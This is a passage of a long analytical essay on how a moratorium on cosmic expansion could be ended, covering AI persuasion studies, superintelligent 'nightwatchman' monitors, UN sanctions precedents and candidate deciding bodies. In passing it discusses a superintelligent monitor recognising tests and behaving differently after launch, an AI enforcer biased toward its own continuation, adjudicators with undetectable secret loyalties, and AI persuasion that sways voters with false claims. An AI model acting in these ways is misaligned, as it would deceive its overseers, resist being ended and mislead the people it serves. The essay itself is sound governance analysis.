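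Across the first two experiments, 48 per cent of initial opponents who talked to an AI ended up supporting the proposal, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the groups of human persuaders. Suppose 40 per cent of voters favour ending the moratorium and the AI persuades 48 per cent of the rest. If no supporters change sides, support rises to about 69 per cent, enough for a two-thirds majority. At the human persuaders' rates, it would reach only 54 to 60 per cent.

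The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. The number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

Among participants whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A vote held immediately after an AI campaign would therefore be especially easy to manipulate, and waiting a year might remove most of the effect. But these conversations lasted about 14 minutes, and the experiment can't show what would happen if people consulted the same persuasive adviser every day for decades.

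AI advisers could also entrench disagreement, because people may choose advisers that share their worldview, as politicians often do. Having separate groups deliberate with independently built advisers could help detect both problems. If groups that started with different views reached the same conclusion, that would be better evidence of real convergence than agreement in a single worldwide discussion.

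### Decisions that cannot wait

Stocker's main objection is that humanity could not begin a long reflection without first making many of the decisions the reflection was supposed to postpone. Ending the risk of nuclear war might require a world government, or one power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Stopping anyone from breaking the reflection might require authoritarian institutions. People might need much longer lives to accept a project that would otherwise outlast them by hundreds of generations. An article on the EA Forum describes the resulting criticism that nearly every way of making humanity safe closes off some options, so dividing the future into a stage for safety and a stage for reflection may make no sense.

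In Ord's version, people could still do things they were confident would not turn out to be major, irreversible mistakes. He also accepts that humanity may need to lock in a few constraints to avoid much larger losses of freedom, and suggests making them hard to overturn, like constitutional provisions, rather than permanent. MichaelA adds that a civilisation that reached the long reflection would probably have learned to prevent unilateral disasters along the way, though this doesn't explain how a civilisation could get that far.

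A moratorium on expansion is easier to defend because it postpones much less, and nobody has to settle first whether people should live longer or enhance their minds. But it requires an enforcer able to stop every settlement probe, and the choice of who controls it could shape everything that follows. The deliberators should therefore review the enforcer as well as the plans for space, though they may judge the enforcer poorly. Stocker notes that Aristotle defended slavery while living in a slave society, and suspects that the philosophers of the long reflection would defend their own society just as blindly.

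Stocker considers whether reflecting very quickly would avoid these problems. He cites an estimate that a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² operations a second, while all human thought so far amounts to about 10³⁶ operations. The computer could match that total in a millionth of a second. But people would first have to build it, and Stocker thinks they might make the most dangerous choices while doing so.

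He also argues that if the first group to leave would gain enough, everyone would expect somebody to break the reflection, which would make breaking it even more attractive. He concludes that people would know the reflection had no chance of being completed. This conclusion is too strong, because a group has less reason to launch if the enforcer is likely to stop it. But his argument is a good reason to avoid an end condition that nobody expects to be met.

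### Whether a waiting society would think well

Critics also worry that a society that stopped growing would reason worse. Engineering and trade reward people for being right about the world, and some of the habits they teach may carry over into moral thought. Without growth, one group could gain only at another's expense, and people would have more reason to use moral arguments to compete for resources. Bad ideas could then spread because they were flattering or fashionable. On this view, humanity should continue its moral reflection while it expands.

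Ord replies that life and progress in most areas would continue. His comparison with the Renaissance partly supports the critics, though, because Renaissance Italy was full of rival cities that traded and fought with one another. A moratorium on expansion would preserve more of this rivalry than a general halt to progress would, since people could still compete and build throughout the solar system. Humanity now uses about 20 trillion watts, and if that grew by 3 per cent a year, it would take about 1,000 years to reach the Sun's entire output, although automated industry might reach that limit sooner. The objection is therefore much stronger against a reflection of 10,000 years than against one of a few decades.

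Settlements within the solar system could also try out different values, and people could move between them. This would provide some of the evidence that argument alone lacks, but waiting for the results would limit how much AI could shorten the reflection. Learning how children fare when they grow up under a new way of life takes about 20 years, so three successive trials would take about 60 years, however fast the computers were.

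## Ending it when safeguards are ready

Ending the moratorium through an agreed allocation or a shared conclusion depends on consent, which a party can always withhold. The drafters could instead tie the end to a capability, such as a system that stops settlers from doing catastrophic harm. A party can't prevent the system from working by refusing to agree, though it can deny that the system works. The greater risk is that nobody can build the system, because the moratorium would then last forever even if every party wanted it to end.

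### Dangers that grow with the number of settlements

Jordan Stone (2025) argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that interstellar travel should wait until people can prevent disasters capable of destroying a civilisation of any size. His main example is vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its most stable state, and if it isn't, a violent enough event might tip a small region into a more stable one. The change would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming, and it would tear apart all the matter it reached. His other examples include strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact, and self-copying machines built to kill.

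Settling more planets protects humanity against asteroids, but each independent settlement is another place where one of these disasters could start. If *N* settlements each have a chance *p* per century of starting one, the chance that at least one does so within *t* centuries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Nt*).

In a comment on the essay, Ord gives a simple model of the trade-off. Each planet has a 10 per cent chance per century of destroying its own civilisation and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone's. Survivors can resettle the planets that fail, so humanity ends only if every planet fails in the same century or one planet destroys them all. Ord chose the numbers arbitrarily, and the row for 1,000 planets is an addition to his example.

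| Settled planets | Chance per century that humanity ends |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 per cent |
| 2 | 1 per cent |
| 6 | about 7 in a million |
| 1,000 | 0.1 per cent |
| 1 million | 63 per cent |

With 100 billion settlements, keeping the total risk of disaster to one per cent per century would require each settlement's risk to be 1 in 10 trillion per century. Ord is unsure whether that is possible. Even if it were, the chance of disaster within 10,000 years would be 63 per cent, so the risk would also have to keep falling.

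Stone therefore wants a governance system that spreads at least as fast as the settlers and nobody can overthrow or evade. It would have to know every route to a galaxy-wide disaster or astronomical suffering, observe anyone taking one, and have the power to stop them. He says these last requirements "basically describe God". The system would also need to deal with any aliens it met.

Another commenter, Michael StJules, objects that Stone may treat the risks as more independent than they are. If vacuum decay is physically impossible, a trillion settlements are as safe from it as one. If a danger is real, the chance of disaster can approach certainty as settlements multiply, but the overall chance can't exceed the chance that at least one of the dangers is real.

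Stone's guesses allow a rough estimate of that chance. He gives vacuum decay a 50 per cent chance of being possible, strange matter 20 per cent and several more speculative dangers 10 per cent each. Treating these as independent, and allowing for his doubts about whether each would be fatal, gives a 71 per cent chance that at least one physical danger is real and deadly. If the speculative dangers get one per cent each, which he calls the conservative figure, and vacuum decay gets the 25 per cent that Forethought cites from Damon Binder, the estimate falls to 28 per cent. These calculations are illustrations, but Stone's follow-up essay, *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026), gives a similar range of 20 to 70 per cent, "depending on the day".

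The commenter Lukas Finnveden doubts that people could trigger everything physics permits. A black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kg is a coherent idea, for example, but the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kg, so nobody could make one. He also expects defence to beat attack in space, because a distant attacker must concentrate energy on a tiny target that can move unpredictably. Stone used to expect attackers to win but now leans towards defence. An advantage for defence would make killer machines less of a threat, but it wouldn't help against vacuum decay.

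Fast probes would not escape a disaster either, at least not for a very long time. One reader suggested that probes leaving in opposite directions would separate at nearly twice the speed of light, so no disaster could catch them all. Another corrected him, pointing out that two probes each travelling at 70 per cent of light speed separate at 94 per cent as measured from either one. A disaster spreading at light speed would still catch them unless the expansion of space eventually carried them out of reach.

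Finnveden and others expect people to solve the problem by sending AI monitors with the settlers. This view challenges Stone's pessimism but supports his condition for ending the moratorium, because the monitors have to be ready before the settlers leave. Stone concedes that an early, slow mission might not be fatal, since a faster craft could overtake it and deliver an invitation to accept the governance system.

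### What each probe would carry

Forethought developed the idea of travelling monitors in its nightwatchman proposal of August 2026. The AI on each probe would be a superintelligence able to overpower anyone in the colony. To keep that advantage, it would watch the colony's industry and make sure any new superintelligence was either aligned with it or unable to interfere.

The nightwatchman AI would enforce a universal code that forbids seizing others' property, destroying the universe or creating astronomical suffering. It would need to audit how the colony used its computers and other resources. Every probe leaving the colony would have to carry its own copy of the AI. The AI would also stop launches that broke any agreed rules against racing. Otherwise, the settlers would govern themselves.

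The nightwatchman could also enforce contracts between distant parties. For example, a person on Earth might agree to create happy minds if someone in Andromeda runs digital copies of him in return. Without a local enforcer, he could keep his side of the deal for more than two million years before learning that the other party had cheated. Forethought also considers having the nightwatchman collect taxes for public goods, but is undecided.

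Nightwatchmen must be in place before the first probe leaves that could win a race for resources or trigger a galaxy-wide disaster. Forethought warns against sending them later, because the settlers might outrun or overpower them. Slow probes and probes that can't copy themselves would not need nightwatchmen. Forethought says nobody yet knows what capabilities would make a probe dangerous enough to need them.

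Legitimate authorities could send the nightwatchmen updates, perhaps after people vote to add a prohibition or discover a new way to destroy the universe. Because messages can't travel faster than light, a vote that included settlers in Andromeda would take at least 5 million years, and the nightwatchmen there would learn the result 2.5 million years after that. Eventually the most distant settlements would receive no messages.

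Forethought would consider delaying the first launches until people had reflected on the design and rules, and until technology was nearly mature, so that the designers knew which dangers to guard against. It expects science within the solar system to reveal those dangers first, which would make later safety updates unnecessary. If launches began before that, safety would depend on messages that might arrive too late.

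The nightwatchmen might eventually switch themselves off after people had settled every reachable star system, ideally once the expansion of space had cut the galaxies off from one another. A disaster in one galaxy could then no longer spread to the others. Forethought thinks most lives might be lived after that point, free of surveillance, but admits that nothing would prevent a galaxy's inhabitants from creating enormous suffering.

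### The drawbacks and the missing guarantee

Forethought concedes that the proposal would lock in whatever code the parties chose. A broad code that was hard to change could block moral progress, but settlers could evade a narrow code or alter one that was too easy to change. The proposal might also require surveillance of every large industrial facility in each star system, which some people would see as incompatible with freedom or privacy.

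A bug shared by every nightwatchman could be disastrous everywhere. Using several designs would reduce that risk but make it more likely that at least one design was flawed. If each design has a one per cent chance of a fatal flaw, using ten independent designs instead of one raises the chance of at least one flaw from one per cent to about 10 per cent. But if each design guards a tenth of the settlements, a single flaw would affect only that tenth. Ten designs are therefore safer against local tyranny, while one design is safer against vacuum decay, which could start from a single unguarded settlement.

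Forethought's support depends on a strong guarantee that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. It thinks people will probably be able to build such provably secure systems eventually, but it would probably oppose the proposal if they can't. It also rejects letting settlers leave and govern themselves without such a safeguard. If the guarantee is impossible, someone who rejects both options has no obvious way to end the moratorium.

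An end clause could permit some kinds of settlement even if nobody ever built a trustworthy nightwatchman. In a comment, Ord suggests that machines without people could harvest energy, settlers could live happily with simple technology, or people could live in virtual worlds with no power over the world outside. Somebody would still have to make sure that the settlers stayed harmless, so these options need safeguards too, though perhaps simpler ones.

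### Testing before the first launch

A commenter on Forethought's proposal suggests running tests within the solar system by raising people's resources tenfold at a time and pausing after each step to see what went wrong. The commenter counts roughly nine steps before each person has a full share of the Sun's output. Measured by energy, it would take 13 steps, because the Sun emits about 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses. Those 13 steps would take 260 years if each needed 20 years of observation.

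The testers could also cut a colony off from all messages for decades, give it a prototype nightwatchman and pay experts to try to defeat the prototype. This would reveal many ordinary faults, but it couldn't reproduce millions of years of cultural drift. Nobody could test the defence against vacuum decay with a real attempt to cause it. A superintelligent AI might also recognise a test and behave differently after launch.

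Testing alone could never show that the nightwatchmen were reliable enough. Forethought asks for "100% reliability", which a footnote defines as an expected number of failures far below one across all civilisations and all time. If people settled all of the roughly 10²¹ reachable stars and accepted a 1% risk that any nightwatchman would fail, each one's chance of failing in its lifetime could be at most 10⁻²³, or 10⁻³² a year if it lasted a billion years.

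If a million prototypes ran for 1,000 years without failing, they would accumulate a billion machine-years. By a standard statistical rule, the 95 per cent upper limit on the yearly failure rate would then be 3 divided by that number, or 3 in a billion, which is more than 20 orders of magnitude too high.

Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and formal verification could provide what the safeguards still lack. Formal verification means proving mathematically that software meets its specification, but the proof can't show that the specification captures what people meant. For example, a comment on *AI 2040 Plan A* raises the question of what exactly makes an experience bad, which someone would have to answer before writing a precise ban on torture. If the definition were poor, even a perfectly verified nightwatchman would fail in every colony at once.

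### Recognising technological maturity

Forethought doesn't define technological maturity. The term usually means that people can do nearly everything that is physically and practically possible. Using that literally as the condition for ending a moratorium would require people to know how much remains undiscovered.

People deciding whether to end the moratorium might look for a slowdown in the discovery of new dangers. Stone listed 100 dangers from space, charted how many people had discovered in each decade, and found signs that the rate had passed its peak. But he notes that the same chart would have looked much more worrying in 1980, and that an intelligence explosion could speed discovery up again. He guesses that he has named fewer than half of the real galaxy-wide dangers, and compares himself to an ancient Roman trying to predict the dangers of AI.

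Comparing independent searches would give a better estimate. If one team finds 50 dangers, another finds 40, and 20 appear on both lists, the usual estimate of the total is 50 × 40 ÷ 20, or 100. The teams have found 70 between them, so about 30 remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because teams that share theories of physics tend to miss the same dangers.

The moratorium might prevent maturity, since it confines research to one solar system. Stone notes that nobody knows whether triggering vacuum decay would take the energy of one star, a hundred stars or a whole galaxy. If the decisive experiments need more energy than the Sun can supply, the parties may be unable to complete them while the ban is in force.

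A better treaty would list the specific findings required before launches could begin. These might include whether vacuum decay is possible, how much energy it would take, and how small a probe could start a race. According to Stone, progress in particle physics should eventually show whether vacuum decay is possible. The treaty would also need to specify what happens if a question can't be answered, since one unsolved problem could otherwise prolong the moratorium forever.

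### The Statement on Superintelligence

A proposal about AI has the same kind of end condition. In October 2025, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is broad scientific agreement that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and strong public support for building it. The institute has since counted more than 134,000 signatures.

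The Statement requires both a technical condition and public consent, but it doesn't specify who decides whether either has been met. It doesn't say which scientists count, what share of them makes a consensus, or how to measure public support. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. The poll measures support for the prohibition, not for ending it.

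The words "not lifted before" also make the two conditions necessary but not sufficient. The prohibition continues by default, so nobody would have to end it even if both conditions were met. A moratorium on expansion that copied this wording could keep people at home after the nightwatchman had passed every test. If its drafters want the ban to end once the safeguards are ready, they should write that explicitly.

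*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which followed in March 2026, comes closer to specifying who would judge whether safeguards are ready. It calls for review before anyone develops highly autonomous AI that is not obviously controllable, and for independent overseers with real authority to prohibit it. Who should have that authority over a moratorium on cosmic expansion is a separate problem.

Dean Ball, a critic of the Statement, objected most to its end condition. In an exchange reported in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he said he would have stayed silent if the Statement had opposed superintelligence forever. A ban "until proven safe" worried him because he couldn't see how existing research could continue under it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the Statement, was surprised because he assumed its drafters had meant the condition as a concession to people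 like Ball.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". This is a good defence of a public appeal, but a treaty has to define such terms eventually, or its parties will argue over them when they want the ban to end.

According to the post, which supports the Statement, it is doubtful that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe, and builders can only reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A reader asks whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, would have met the Statement's conditions in advance. A treaty could avoid an impossible standard by setting a maximum acceptable risk, but for a nightwatchman that maximum might be far too small to measure.

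Ball's worry about research is less serious for a moratorium on expansion, because engineers could build and test nightwatchmen throughout the solar system during it. But a nightwatchman is a superintelligence. If states also banned superintelligence, they would have to end that ban before anyone could build the nightwatchmen needed to end the moratorium. If the ban on superintelligence had a 90 per cent chance of ever ending, and the moratorium had a 90 per cent chance of ending once it had, settlers would have only an 81 per cent chance of ever leaving.

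## Who may declare the matter settled

Every end condition, including one that looks automatic, needs a body to decide whether it has been met. Somebody has to certify that a nightwatchman passed its tests, or that an allocation received enough valid votes. Even a fixed date can cause a dispute. In October 2025, members of the United Nations disagreed about whether a resolution with a ten-year limit had expired.

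A deciding body should be legitimate, meaning that even the parties who lose accept its right to decide. It should be independent of anyone who gains from the result, and hard to capture through bribes, threats or control of its appointments. It should still exist when the parties need it, perhaps centuries after they signed the treaty. Its voting rule can matter as much as its membership, as two sets of UN sanctions show.

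### Sanctions on Iraq and Iran

The UN Security Council has 15 members. A decision on a matter of substance needs nine votes and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, France or the United Kingdom. If a measure continues until the Council votes to end it, any of these five can keep it in force by vetoing the resolution to end it. The legal scholar David Caron called this the "reverse veto", according to *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (Galbraith 2015).

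After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* provided that the ban on buying Iraqi goods would end "upon Council agreement" that Iraq had completed a list of disarmament steps. Iraq could therefore complete every step and remain under sanctions, because a single permanent member could block that agreement. Galbraith notes that the United States' reverse veto prevented any easing of the sanctions.

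Part of the standard was also vague. The Council promised to review the ban on sales to Iraq every 60 days in light of Iraq's policies, including how it implemented "all relevant resolutions". According to MERIP (1995), a research group on the Middle East, some members thought these included a resolution on Iraq's treatment of its own people that had no precise criteria for compliance. A member that wanted to keep the sanctions could always find something Iraq had not done. The Council lifted most of the sanctions only in May 2003, after an American-led invasion had overthrown the government.

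Regular reviews do not remove a reverse veto. In *Resolution 689 (1991)*, the UN Security Council noted that only a further decision could end the UN observer mission on the border between Iraq and Kuwait, and promised to review the mission every six months. Under a moratorium with the same rule, one state could block the exit at every annual review for a thousand years.

The UN Security Council used a different method for Iran. Its *Resolution 2231 (2015)* put into effect a deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme. Earlier sanctions would end when the Council received a report from the International Atomic Energy Agency confirming that Iran had taken the agreed steps. Ending them required no further vote, so no permanent member could block it. The resolution would expire ten years after the deal's adoption day.

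Until then, any state in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. The snapback, as diplomats called it, reversed the effect of the veto, because a permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto the resolution needed to stop them.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice in August 2025, less than two months before the resolution was due to expire. In September, a draft to extend the ten-year term until April 2026 failed, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, according to the Jewish Virtual Library. The draft was five votes short, so it would have failed even without a veto. The sanctions then returned by default. If the rules had required a vote to bring them back, Russia or China could have vetoed that.

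Most Council members held that the sanctions had returned on 27 September. Russia argued that the Europeans had lost the right to use the snapback by violating the deal themselves, and pointed out that the United States had abandoned the deal in 2018. France denied any violation. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* records these arguments from a meeting in March 2026.

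Tehran Times' *End of the 'unipolar order'* (2026) reports that China's ambassador said the resolution had expired on 18 October 2025. Iran's Foreign Ministry cited 121 states that wanted the resolution to end on schedule, and denied that UN officials had any authority to decide the matter. Ten years earlier, Galbraith had read the resolution as expiring on schedule only if nobody had used the snapback first. Everyone knew the scheduled date, but there was no judge both sides accepted who could decide whether the August notice was valid.

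Two later votes show how much the voting rule matters. In March 2026, Russia and China opposed holding a meeting on the sanctions. The Council voted 11 to 2 to hold it, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, and the meeting went ahead because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. In September, the Council voted on whether to keep a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions. Nichols (2026), in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, reports the same split, with the same two states abstaining. This time the two votes against were vetoes, and the panel's mandate ended.

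A similar dispute over a moratorium would be much more dangerous. While governments argue about sanctions, some trade with Iran and others do not, and either group can change its policy later. If half the parties thought a ban on expansion had expired, they could launch probes, and the other half could not undo the launches by winning the argument afterwards. A snapback has the same limitation, since restoring the ban would not bring back the probes.

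Drafters can still use Galbraith's division of clauses like the snapback into three parts: who may activate them, what standard that party must apply, and how long the change takes to come into effect. Before 2015, the Council had occasionally given the Secretary-General the power to activate such a clause, with a precise standard to apply. For example, sanctions on the former Yugoslavia would end a fixed time after he reported that Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia had signed the Dayton peace accords. Anyone can check whether accords have been signed, whereas a standard of "adequate safeguards" would leave far more to the judgement of whoever wrote the report.

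Under a moratorium, a delay between the declaration and the first legal launch would give the parties time to challenge the decision, but they would also spend it preparing to race. Galbraith similarly warns that if a permission to use force is due to end in 60 days, the countries using it might fight harder to finish in time.

### How many parties may refuse

The Council has only five veto holders, while a treaty that required every state's consent would have 193. If, for illustration, each veto holder has an independent 95 per cent chance of consenting to end the ban, the chance that all *n* consent is 0.95ⁿ. The table also shows the results of repeated votes under two opposite assumptions about those who refuse.

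| Veto holders | Chance that all consent in one vote | Average number of votes needed if everyone decides afresh each time | Chance that the ban never ends if refusers never change their minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77 per cent | 1.3 | 23 per cent |
| 20 | 36 per cent | 2.8 | 64 per cent |
| 193 | 0.005 per cent | about 20,000 | 99.995 per cent |

With 20 veto holders who decide afresh each year, the ban would probably end within a few years. If a government refuses for a lasting reason, such as a religious objection to expansion, further votes will not end the ban. The number of veto holders therefore matters most when their reasons for refusing are likely to last.

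Unanimity is more likely when states' decisions are correlated. If the 193 states belonged to five blocs that each voted as one, the chance of unanimous consent would be 77 per cent, the same as for five independent states. If all the states relied on the same evidence and always reached the same conclusion, the chance would be 95 per cent, however many states there were. But a single bloc that refused permanently would still prevent everyone from expanding.

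The 95 per cent figure is probably too high anyway, because states can use their vetoes to bargain. A state that would otherwise consent can refuse until the others offer it a larger share of the galaxies, and if one state succeeds, the rest have reason to try. For all 193 states to have a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, each would need about a 99.95 per cent chance of consenting.

A two-thirds rule removes the individual veto and requires 129 of 193 states to vote for ending the ban. If each state independently has a 75 per cent chance of favouring this, the vote succeeds more than 99 per cent of the time. At 60 per cent, it succeeds only about 3 per cent of the time. A few objections therefore hardly affect the result, which depends on how widely states support the decision. Blocs weaken this advantage, since 65 states that always vote together can prevent an exit for ever, as a little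 over a quarter of the votes can in the whaling commission.

### Why the enforcer should not judge its own end

An enforcer would know most about what everyone was building, but if it decided when the ban ended, it might be biased toward keeping the ban, because ending it would end the enforcer's job and perhaps its existence. Its staff could lose their careers, and an AI system might have learned to value its own continuation or simply to value preventing launches. An enforcer whose controllers secretly wanted to launch would have the opposite bias and might declare the ban over as soon as their probes were ready.

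In either case nobody could easily correct the mistake. A biased judge on Earth depends on the police to carry out her orders, but an enforcer able to stop every probe could carry out its own. The case for the old legal rule that no one may be a judge in their own cause is therefore stronger here than in most human disputes.

Excluding the enforcer completely would waste its knowledge. It might know that a company had hidden launchers behind an asteroid, or that a prototype safeguard had failed. Without this evidence, the deciding body could legalise launches at the wrong moment. It would also need the enforcer to help end the ban in an orderly way, for example by making sure that nobody left before the agreed day.

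An enforcer's testimony would be stronger evidence when it went against the enforcer's own interest. Suppose the deciding body thinks there is an even chance that the end condition has been met. An enforcer that wants to keep its job says the condition has been met 20 per cent of the time when it has, and 5 per cent of the time when it has not. An admission would then raise the probability to 80 per cent, while a denial would lower it only to 46 per cent. The deciding body should therefore take an admission seriously and demand independent evidence for a denial.

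The treaty could also let the enforcer delay a decision once, for perhaps a year, if it published its reasons. It should not be able to repeat the delay, since that would amount to a veto.

Separating the two roles still leaves the enforcer with some power. If two bodies each claimed to be the rightful deciding body, as might happen after a civil war or a disputed election, the enforcer would have to obey one of them. If it continued to stop probes, it would side with those who thought the ban was still in force. Iran's complaint about UN officials had the same basis, because officials who treat sanctions as restored help settle a question nobody asked them to judge. The treaty should state how the enforcer is to recognise the deciding body and what it must do if it cannot.

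### Comparing the candidates

Apart from the enforcer, the main candidates are the founding states, a supermajority of all states, a court or technical panel, a world referendum and an AI adjudicator. The ratings in the table are rough judgements.

| Deciding body | Legitimacy | Independence | Resistance to capture | Chance that it exists when needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The enforcer | Low | Very low | Uncertain, and capture would be hard to reverse | High |
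| Founding states | Declines over time | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Supermajority of all states | Fairly high | Moderate | Fairly high | Moderate |
| Court or technical panel | High on facts, low on values | High if its appointments are secure | Moderate | Low unless vacancies fill automatically |
| World referendum | Very high | Moderate | Low against mass persuasion | High, if somebody can organise it |
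| AI adjudicator | Low at present | Depends on who builds it | Unknown | High |

The founding states would understand the treaty's purpose because they negotiated it. They would probably include the states with the best launchers, which would have the largest interest in the result. Their legitimacy would decline as power and population moved elsewhere. The permanent members of the UN Security Council, for example, are still the main victors of a war that ended in 1945. If all the founders must consent and one disappears without a successor, it can never give its consent. Russia took over the Soviet Union's seat when the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, but a treaty should not rely on such arrangements being made in time.

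A supermajority of all states would be harder to buy, since a briber would have to win over dozens of governments. But Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would have the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. The 129 smallest states, enough for a two-thirds majority, contain less than a tenth of the world's population, so they could end the ban against the wishes of the governments representing everyone else. Requiring that the states in favour also represent most of the world's people would prevent this, but it would give the largest countries more power to block an end to the ban.

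A court or panel works best when the question is factual. The International Atomic Energy Agency could verify that Iran had taken specified technical steps, and a panel of engineers could likewise report that a nightwatchman had met a stated failure rate. But engineers have no special authority to say whether an allocation is fair or whether humanity has reflected long enough.

The larger danger is that a state hostile to the panel's findings will stop it from working. The experts on the Iran sanctions never started work because the Council could not reach the consensus needed to appoint them. The Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) adds that a Russian veto ended UN monitoring of sanctions on North Korea in March 2024. If a moratorium can end only after a panel's finding, a party that wants the ban to continue can prolong it by blocking appointments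 to the panel.

Automatic appointments would help keep the panel's seats filled. Judges at the International Court of Justice stay in office until successors replace them, so a deadlock over a successor does not leave the seat empty. A moratorium could go further by filling vacancies by lottery from a list of qualified people if the parties missed a deadline. The panel would also need its own funding, since a state that cannot veto an appointment may still be able to cut off salaries.

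A world referendum would have the strongest claim to speak for people alive at the time, but its result would depend on who wrote the question and when they asked it. The persuasion experiments described earlier suggest that a well-funded AI campaign could change a close result, at least for a few months. Somebody must also have the duty to hold the referendum, count the votes and keep the list of voters. If the enforcer had that duty, it could stay in power by never calling the vote.

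An AI adjudicator could read every submission, work for centuries, keep copies in many places and apply the treaty more consistently than a changing group of judges. But Forethought cites research warning that AI systems could have undetectable secret loyalties. Such an adjudicator might rule fairly for a hundred years and then favour its builder in a more important case.

Using several adjudicators from rival builders would reduce the risk from hidden loyalties. If each of three adjudicators has a 5 per cent chance of a hidden loyalty, and the flaws are independent and serve the same party, the chance that at least two are compromised is about 0.7 per cent. If all three come from the same source and share any flaw, the chance is still 5 per cent. The adjudicators should also be different systems from the enforcer, or the enforcer would in effect be judging itself.

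Durability is a problem for every human institution on the list. The UN is about 80 years old. By the rule of succession used earlier for moral views, it has about an even chance of lasting another 80 years and less than an 8 per cent chance of lasting another 1,000. The estimate is crude, but it suggests that a treaty meant to outlast a few generations should name a successor to its deciding body and a second body to replace that successor if it also ends.

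A broad supermajority seems best for questions of value, and a panel with protected appointments for questions of fact. AI systems could advise both. But requiring both to approve would add a veto, so the panel should rule only on the facts that the treaty assigns to it.

### Votes for future people and digital minds

Most of the people affected by the decision do not yet exist. Giving them a vote is harder than giving them a claim to resources, the problem discussed earlier, because a trustee can hold their share in reserve but somebody has to cast their vote now. A guardian could argue their case but could not know their views. Some would exist only if settlement began soon, and others would inherit any mistakes the first settlers made.

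A guardian with a full veto could keep the ban for ever if she opposed all expansion. Even a guardian who usually consented would make agreement less likely. If five states each consented independently with 95 per cent probability, the chance that all five would agree is 77 per cent, and adding a guardian with the same probability of consenting would lower it to 74 per cent. Giving her only a right to be heard and to demand one delay seems safer.

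A long moratorium would let some future people vote themselves rather than through a guardian. If nobody lived beyond 100, every voter a century after the signing would have been born after it. Those voters could decide whether to continue the ban, but they could not reverse a launch that an earlier generation had approved. This is a reason to require a larger majority to permit launches than to postpone them, though that rule would also make a permanent moratorium more likely.

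Digital minds raise the opposite problem, since there could quickly be too many of them. If one mind were copied and the total doubled every month, there would be more than 8 billion after 33 months, enough to outvote all of humanity. The copies might sincerely hold the same opinion, but whoever made the original could have chosen that opinion. Limiting each family of copies to one vote would not stop a manufacturer from designing a billion different minds that all wanted to launch.

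Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) recommends fixing each country's voting power in advance. The note points out that populations may become able to grow rapidly through digital citizens, or through artificial wombs and robots that raise children. If votes were allocated by population, the country that grew fastest could seize control.

The note acknowledges that fixed votes could become very disproportionate. Suppose two countries each start with 100 million people and equal votes, and one grows to 10 billion while the other stays the same. Each citizen of the larger country then has a hundredth of the influence of a citizen of the other. If the country grew in order to gain power, the rule is working as intended. But if those 10 billion are people or digital minds with lives of their own, the rule disenfranchises most of them because of how they came to exist.

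The parties could let voting weights change slowly. With increases capped at 10 per cent every 20 years, a country's weight could rise by at most 61 per cent in a century, however fast the country grew. Digital minds would also need some way to vote independently of the companies or governments that ran them, because otherwise giving them votes would mostly give those companies and governments more votes.

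### Who might hold the power in practice

The body named in the treaty might not be the one that decides. According to Forethought, the first project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, which can do nearly all human intellectual work) could become a de facto world government. The project would have to decide whose instructions its AI followed, and the obvious choice would be its own governing board. If the AI then improved very quickly, the board might gain enough power to disarm other countries, stop them from building rival systems and seize resources in space.

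Forethought presents this as a possibility, in a note it describes as work in progress with weakly held recommendations. The scenario depends on progress being fast, sustained and concentrated in one project. The board would then control the enforcer and could also be the party best able to launch. A treaty that named an assembly of states as the deciding body would bind the board only if the board's AI had already been built to obey the assembly on this question.

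The note favours a project led by governments, partly because companies did not design their boards to exercise political power. According to the note, a company is the least likely to become a world government, since its own state could step in. Several governments would be better than one, because if one became authoritarian the others could resist it. They could also prevent each other from lifting a moratorium for private advantage.

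More controversially, Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to a body of all countries. It thinks the United States is unlikely to give up enough power for a global body. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of respondents approved of being governed by the military or a strong leader. In the countries most likely to join such a coalition, the figure was 31 per cent.

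Its other argument is that going from one ruler to 100 million represented people increases representation by eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion increases it by only about one. Future people, animals and digital minds would be unrepresented in both cases. Counting in orders of magnitude is a reasonable way to measure moral diversity, since a hundred million people already hold most of the views that 8 billion do, but it is a poor measure of legitimacy, because the second step gives a say over the galaxies to more than 7 billion people who would otherwise have none. If excluded, they would have good reason to reject a declaration that the matter was settled.

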